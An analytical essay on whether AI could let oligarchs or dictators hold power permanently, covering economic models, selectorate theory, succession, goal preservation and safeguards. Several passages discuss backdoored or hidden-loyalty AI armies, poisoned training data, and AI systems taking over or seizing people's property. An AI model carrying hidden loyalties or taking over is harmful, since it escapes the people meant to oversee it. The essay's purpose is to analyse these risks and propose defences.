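A veto can protect oligarchs from each other, but they also need an income, property that others respect, soldiers or machines that obey, and heirs who want to carry on. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, totalitarian states have typically fallen to war, resistance or failed succession plans. AI could deal with some of these threats much better than any past ruler did, but any one that remains can still bring down a regime.

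### Do owners need customers?

If machines replace the middle class, somebody still has to buy what the machines make. The economist Gilles Saint-Paul (2025) models this common objection in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*. In his model, oligarchs have all the political power, and each owns the modern method of making one product. Saint-Paul works out when they would share the gains from AI and when they would rather block the technology.

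In this model, people buy one of each product, starting with the most basic and moving towards the most luxurious, until their money runs out. The modern production method requires skilled staff however little a company sells, so it is profitable only if enough people can afford the product. AI does the skilled work for almost nothing, which cuts every company's costs. But skilled workers then earn the same basic wage as everyone else, so companies that make luxuries lose their customers.

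A basic income, paid for by a tax on profits, would bring some customers back. The number of products each person can afford is

n = l/[c_O − τ(c_O − c_N)]

Here l is the basic wage and τ is the tax rate. The price of each product, c_O, equals the cost of making it by an older method that anyone can use, and c_N is the cost of making it by the modern method.

Suppose the wage is 100, the price of each product is 10 and the modern cost is 5. Without a tax, people buy the first 10 products. A one-third tax on profits initially raises about 17 per person. People spend that money on products further up the list, whose makers then pay tax too, until the basic income reaches 20 and people buy 12 products. Each oligarch prefers the lowest tax that lets people afford his own product.

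| Product's place on the list | Tax its maker prefers | Profit per customer after tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 or lower | None | 5 |
| 12 | 33% | 3.33 |
| 16 | 75% | 1.25 |
| 20 or higher | No tax rate helps | 0 |

If one oligarch makes the decision, the outcome depends on what he sells. The maker of product 16 wants AI and a tax of 75 per cent. But if the government can't collect that much, he may prefer to block AI, so that skilled workers keep their jobs and go on buying from him. Saint-Paul adds that a ban may be harder to evade than a tax, because a company that needs skilled staff can't produce anything without paying them.

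The outcome changes if oligarchs compete to buy the government's decision, because the side with the most profit at stake wins. Total profits are 50 per person without a tax and 40 with a tax of one third, even though more companies survive with the tax. Saint-Paul explains in his slides for an earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence, The Collapse of the Middle Class, and Oligarchiy* (2024), that a dollar given to the public can't produce more than a dollar of extra profit. Makers of necessities therefore outbid the others, and redistribution falls to zero. These makers turn against AI only if they expect high taxes to come with it, perhaps because of popular pressure. Owners who value their companies' survival for its own sake would pay more to block AI, which can reverse the result.

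Saint-Paul assumes that the oligarchs are too few for their own purchases to matter and that unskilled people still earn a wage. Neither assumption has to hold after full automation. If l is zero, people buy nothing at any tax rate, because there are no profits to tax. But owners of robots, power stations and copper mines could still trade with each other without selling to the public. If they gave the public money and then earned it back, they would have the same amount of money and fewer goods.

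Owners who received nearly all the world's income would still benefit from mass markets, which make some things cheaper. If a chip costs $10 billion to design, each buyer's share of that cost is $10 with a billion buyers but $1 million with 10,000. These owners could afford the million, so their need for customers is a weak protection for everyone else. It probably matters most during the transition, while many companies still depend on ordinary people's spending.

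### Who would enforce ownership?

Trammell and Patel's permanent class of owners also needs other people and the machines to respect its claims. In Stratechery, Thompson finds it odd that AI could become so capable yet remain under human control and subject to 2025 property law. He thinks a loss of human control is more realistic. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar objection in *Dos Capital*. He thinks Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but that they leave some of the most doubtful ones unstated, including that people will keep most of the capital and that property rights will hold at any scale, even for somebody who claims a galaxy.

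Mowshowitz sees a dilemma about whether to let AI systems own property. If they can, the best investors among them will end up with nearly everything, through the same compounding that Trammell and Patel apply to patient families. But AI systems will find it hard to do business without property. He also thinks they might eventually agree to respect each other's property and take people's. He notes that groups with a lot of wealth but little power have often lost their property.

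If the state's police protect a family's robots, the family depends on the state, as companies do now. If the robots obey only the family, the family no longer needs the law, but its power comes from the control codes rather than its shares. Several owners might also defend each other's property titles, as the weaker actors do in Jordan's model of robbery.

The objection is a good reason to doubt that today's shareholders will end up ruling, though the history is mixed. Russian landowners lost their estates after 1917, while many British landowners kept theirs through the Industrial Revolution. The objection is a much weaker reason to expect power to spread out, because whoever takes the family's robots may be a president, a general or an AI system with fewer rivals than the family had.

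### How many people must a ruler satisfy?

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out selectorate theory, which starts from the fact that nobody rules alone. The selectorate is everyone who could become one of the ruler's essential backers, and the winning coalition is the group whose support he needs. A challenger can promise members of this coalition a large reward for changing sides, but once in power he will choose his own coalition and may leave them out.

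A simplified version shows how this affects the price of loyalty. Let W be the size of the coalition and S the size of the selectorate. A challenger offers his backers all the state's revenue in the first year, and after that each of them has a W/S chance of a place that pays as much as it does now. If people value next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, the ruler has to give his coalition this share of revenue to keep it loyal:

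(1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S)

The table uses a δ of 0.9.

| Backers the ruler needs | People who could fill the role | Share of revenue he must give them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 18% |
| 900,000 | 1,000,000 | 53% |
| 18 | 20 | 53% |

The last row could describe a partly automated dictatorship. A ruler might replace 10,000 officers with machines but need 18 of the only 20 engineers who can maintain them. He would then have far fewer people to satisfy, but he would have to pay them far more in total. Automation makes him safer only if the remaining staff are easy to replace.

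The size of the coalition also affects how a ruler treats everyone else, much as the size of the electorate does in Lizzeri and Persico's theory. A billion dollars split among 1,000 backers is $1 million each, but split among 50 million voters it is only $20 each. A ruler who needs the voters therefore does better to spend the money on hospitals, an incentive that disappears if the ruler needs nobody's support.

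*The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik 2012) distinguishes two threats to dictators, one from the masses and one from the elites who share power with them. Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. The count leaves out leaders who died naturally in office or left according to the rules, so it doesn't show how most dictatorships end. Power may also remain just as concentrated when one general overthrows another.

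Automated forces could remove most of these threats. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) point out that a coup requires some of a regime's essential supporters to take part or stand aside, and that AI systems that shared the regime's goals would do neither. An uprising would face machines that could outnumber the population.

Such a regime could also watch everyone. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain. One full-time AI guard per person would have cost $87,600 a year, which no country could have afforded for its whole population. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and a hundredfold drop would cut the cost to $876 a year. They think a dominant regime might need to do much less, as long as it could stop people from building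 weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

### What the machines would depend on

A ruler with automated forces still needs chips, spare parts and electricity. If military robots last five years, he has to replace a fifth of them every year, and a foreign chip supplier could slowly disarm him by refusing to sell. A ruler of the whole world would control all the suppliers, but he would still need their workers until machines could do those jobs.

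A ruler with an AI army would depend on whoever trains and updates the AI. Human armies usually break up gradually, as one unit refuses an order and others follow. A thousand copies of the same model are likely to make the same choice, so small mutinies would disappear, but a single hidden instruction could turn the whole army against the ruler. A plotter who once had to win over dozens of officers might need only access to the training process. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant regime would need, because a hack might do more damage under centralised power than in a divided world.

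A ruler could use several different models that check each other. That would protect him against a fault in one of them, but he would have to trust several teams of engineers instead of one.

### Death and the choice of an heir

Even a ruler with loyal machines will eventually die. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considers whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or only by bad luck. In an extract on Econlib (2005), he calls succession the key to their longevity, because a regime lasts only if each new leader still believes in it. A regime could shelter future leaders from outside ideas, but as long as free countries exist, this would leave it dangerously far behind them. He therefore thinks the most dangerous technology is anything that helps solve the succession problem.

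Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

The two findings are compatible, because most dictators lose power before they would die of old age. Suppose that each year a dictator has a 10 per cent chance of being overthrown and a 3 per cent chance of dying.

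| Threats that remain | Average time in power |
| --- | --- |
| Overthrow and death | About 8 years |
| Overthrow only | 10 years |
| Death only | 33 years |

Ending ageing would add only about two years to a dictator's rule if coups continued. But if automated forces had already ended coups, death would be the only threat left, and removing it would let the dictator rule indefinitely. Studies of past dictators are therefore weak evidence about the effects of a technology that removes several threats at once.

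Estimates of the likelihood of a lasting dictatorship are mostly guesswork. On Econlib (2008), Caplan quotes his own estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* uses a highly simplified calculation to put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent. Caplan also warns that a world government set up to prevent global catastrophes could lead to totalitarianism, whereas Bostrom hopes that a good singleton would protect people from it.

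### Can AI preserve a regime's goals without limit?

A regime run by AI might not need heirs. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers created an AI-run institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years. They claim this would be feasible once AI can do everything people can, but they don't predict that anyone will do it.

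Storing an institution's goals is the easy part of preserving them. If the institution keeps five copies of a file, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage before the next check, the chance that most of them are damaged is about 1 in 100,000. With 11 copies, it is about 1 in 2 billion. Keeping the copies on different continents prevents a local disaster from damaging them all.

Applying old goals to new situations is harder, as disputes over eighteenth-century constitutions show. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing a mind instead of a text, either a digital copy of a founder's brain or an AI system that has spent a long time learning what the founders wanted. Whenever a difficult question came up, the institution would start a fresh copy and ask it, since that copy would have had no time to drift from the original goals. The institution would regularly reset systems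 that had to learn on the job to an earlier state, and have fresher copies supervise them.

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI system exactly the goals its makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept this but think a regime without competitors would have an easier task than today's developers, because it wouldn't need superhuman AI and could test its systems for as long as it liked. If the regime still failed, they expect the AI systems to take over, which would end the ruler's power without giving any to the public.

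Even a fresh copy has to learn about the world before it can judge a new case, and what it learns may change its goals. The institution could brief several copies in different ways and see whether they agreed. If they didn't, it could avoid the subject or, in the extreme, stop all progress in philosophy and technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think these methods would more likely than not be enough, though they can't rule out every source of drift.

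Stopping progress is safe only for a regime with no rivals. If a regime's economy stands still while a rival's grows by 2 per cent a year, the rival's economy grows sevenfold relative to its own within a century. The argument for permanence starts from a power that already dominates the world, so it isn't evidence that one will emerge.

The time spans are another reason for doubt. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime needs a yearly risk of collapse, from all causes, below about 1 in 1.4 million. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an estimate that natural disasters alone have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ruining civilisation, or about 1 in a million per year. They argue that machines would survive most of these disasters because machines don't need crops and can't catch diseases. But nobody could measure a political risk that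 small in advance. If a regime has survived for a century, we can infer only that its yearly risk was probably below 3 per cent.

But a regime doesn't need to last a million years to do enormous harm. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand, it only needs to keep its yearly risk of falling below about 1 in 1,400. It also doesn't need to get everything right at the start, because it could first secure itself for a few decades and use that time to extend its life by centuries.

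The ruler would have to decide whether to keep the ability to change the system's goals. If he keeps it, somebody who deceives or captures him can change them too. If he gives it up and later changes his mind, his own machines will stop him. Some rulers would accept that, but many people who want power want to go on using it.

### Keeping power open to challenge

Most measures against permanent rule have to be in place before power is concentrated, since afterwards the ruler would control the law. The most direct is to divide control of the AI systems. For example, an automated army could require approval from two of three bodies, such as the government, a parliamentary committee and a court, so that nobody could take control of it by capturing one office. Requiring all three would be riskier, because any one of them could stop the army from defending the country. Buying systems from several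 developers would also limit the damage a hidden loyalty in one system could do.

The safeguards listed in *Here Are The Pathways* include audits for secret loyalties, better security for the training process, protection against poisoned training data and limits on surveillance. A president who alone sees the audit results can use them to make sure the machines obey him, so the auditors should also report to parliament and the courts. Keeping people in the police and the army would preserve some ability to refuse orders, but a country might find that hard to sustain if its rivals automated faster.

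Broad ownership would spread revenue and property across the population. If every household owned shares in the machines, its income wouldn't depend on what oligarchs wanted to sell or how much tax on capital they were willing to pay. But a ruler who controlled all the police could cancel those shares as easily as a billionaire's, so broad ownership needs divided control of the police to protect it.

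Some of the techniques for preserving goals could also protect elections. For example, military AI could refuse to obey a president whose term had ended, or stop working for any government that cancelled a vote. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting. Deciding who counts as a voter and who settles a disputed result would be difficult, because those rules would be very hard to correct later.

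| Condition | Helps concentrated power last | Helps break it | Evidence | Measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | Owners can live by trading with each other | Companies still need mass customers | Weak: a model without data | Broad ownership, taxes on capital |
| Property | Owners' machines enforce their claims | A government, rival or AI system takes the assets | Weak: mostly argument, and a mixed history | Broad ownership, independent courts and police |
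| Supporters | Machines replace soldiers and officials | Insiders desert or stage a coup | Good for past dictators, very little for automated forces | Divided control, human police and soldiers, limits on surveillance |
| Technicians, suppliers and AI systems | Machines can build, repair and check each other | Scarce engineers, chip embargoes, hacking, hidden loyalties | Weak: no regime has depended on AI to this extent | Loyalty audits, several developers, secure training |
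| Succession | Rulers stop ageing or hand over to AI | Heirs disagree or want something else | Moderate for past regimes | Term limits that military AI enforces |
| Stability of goals | Stored minds, frequent resets, no new ideas | Learning and unforeseen situations change the goals | Weak: the technology doesn't exist yet | Rules that voters can still change |
| Outside rivals | One power dominates the world | War, or the example of freer and richer countries | Fairly good for past regimes | Several independent states |
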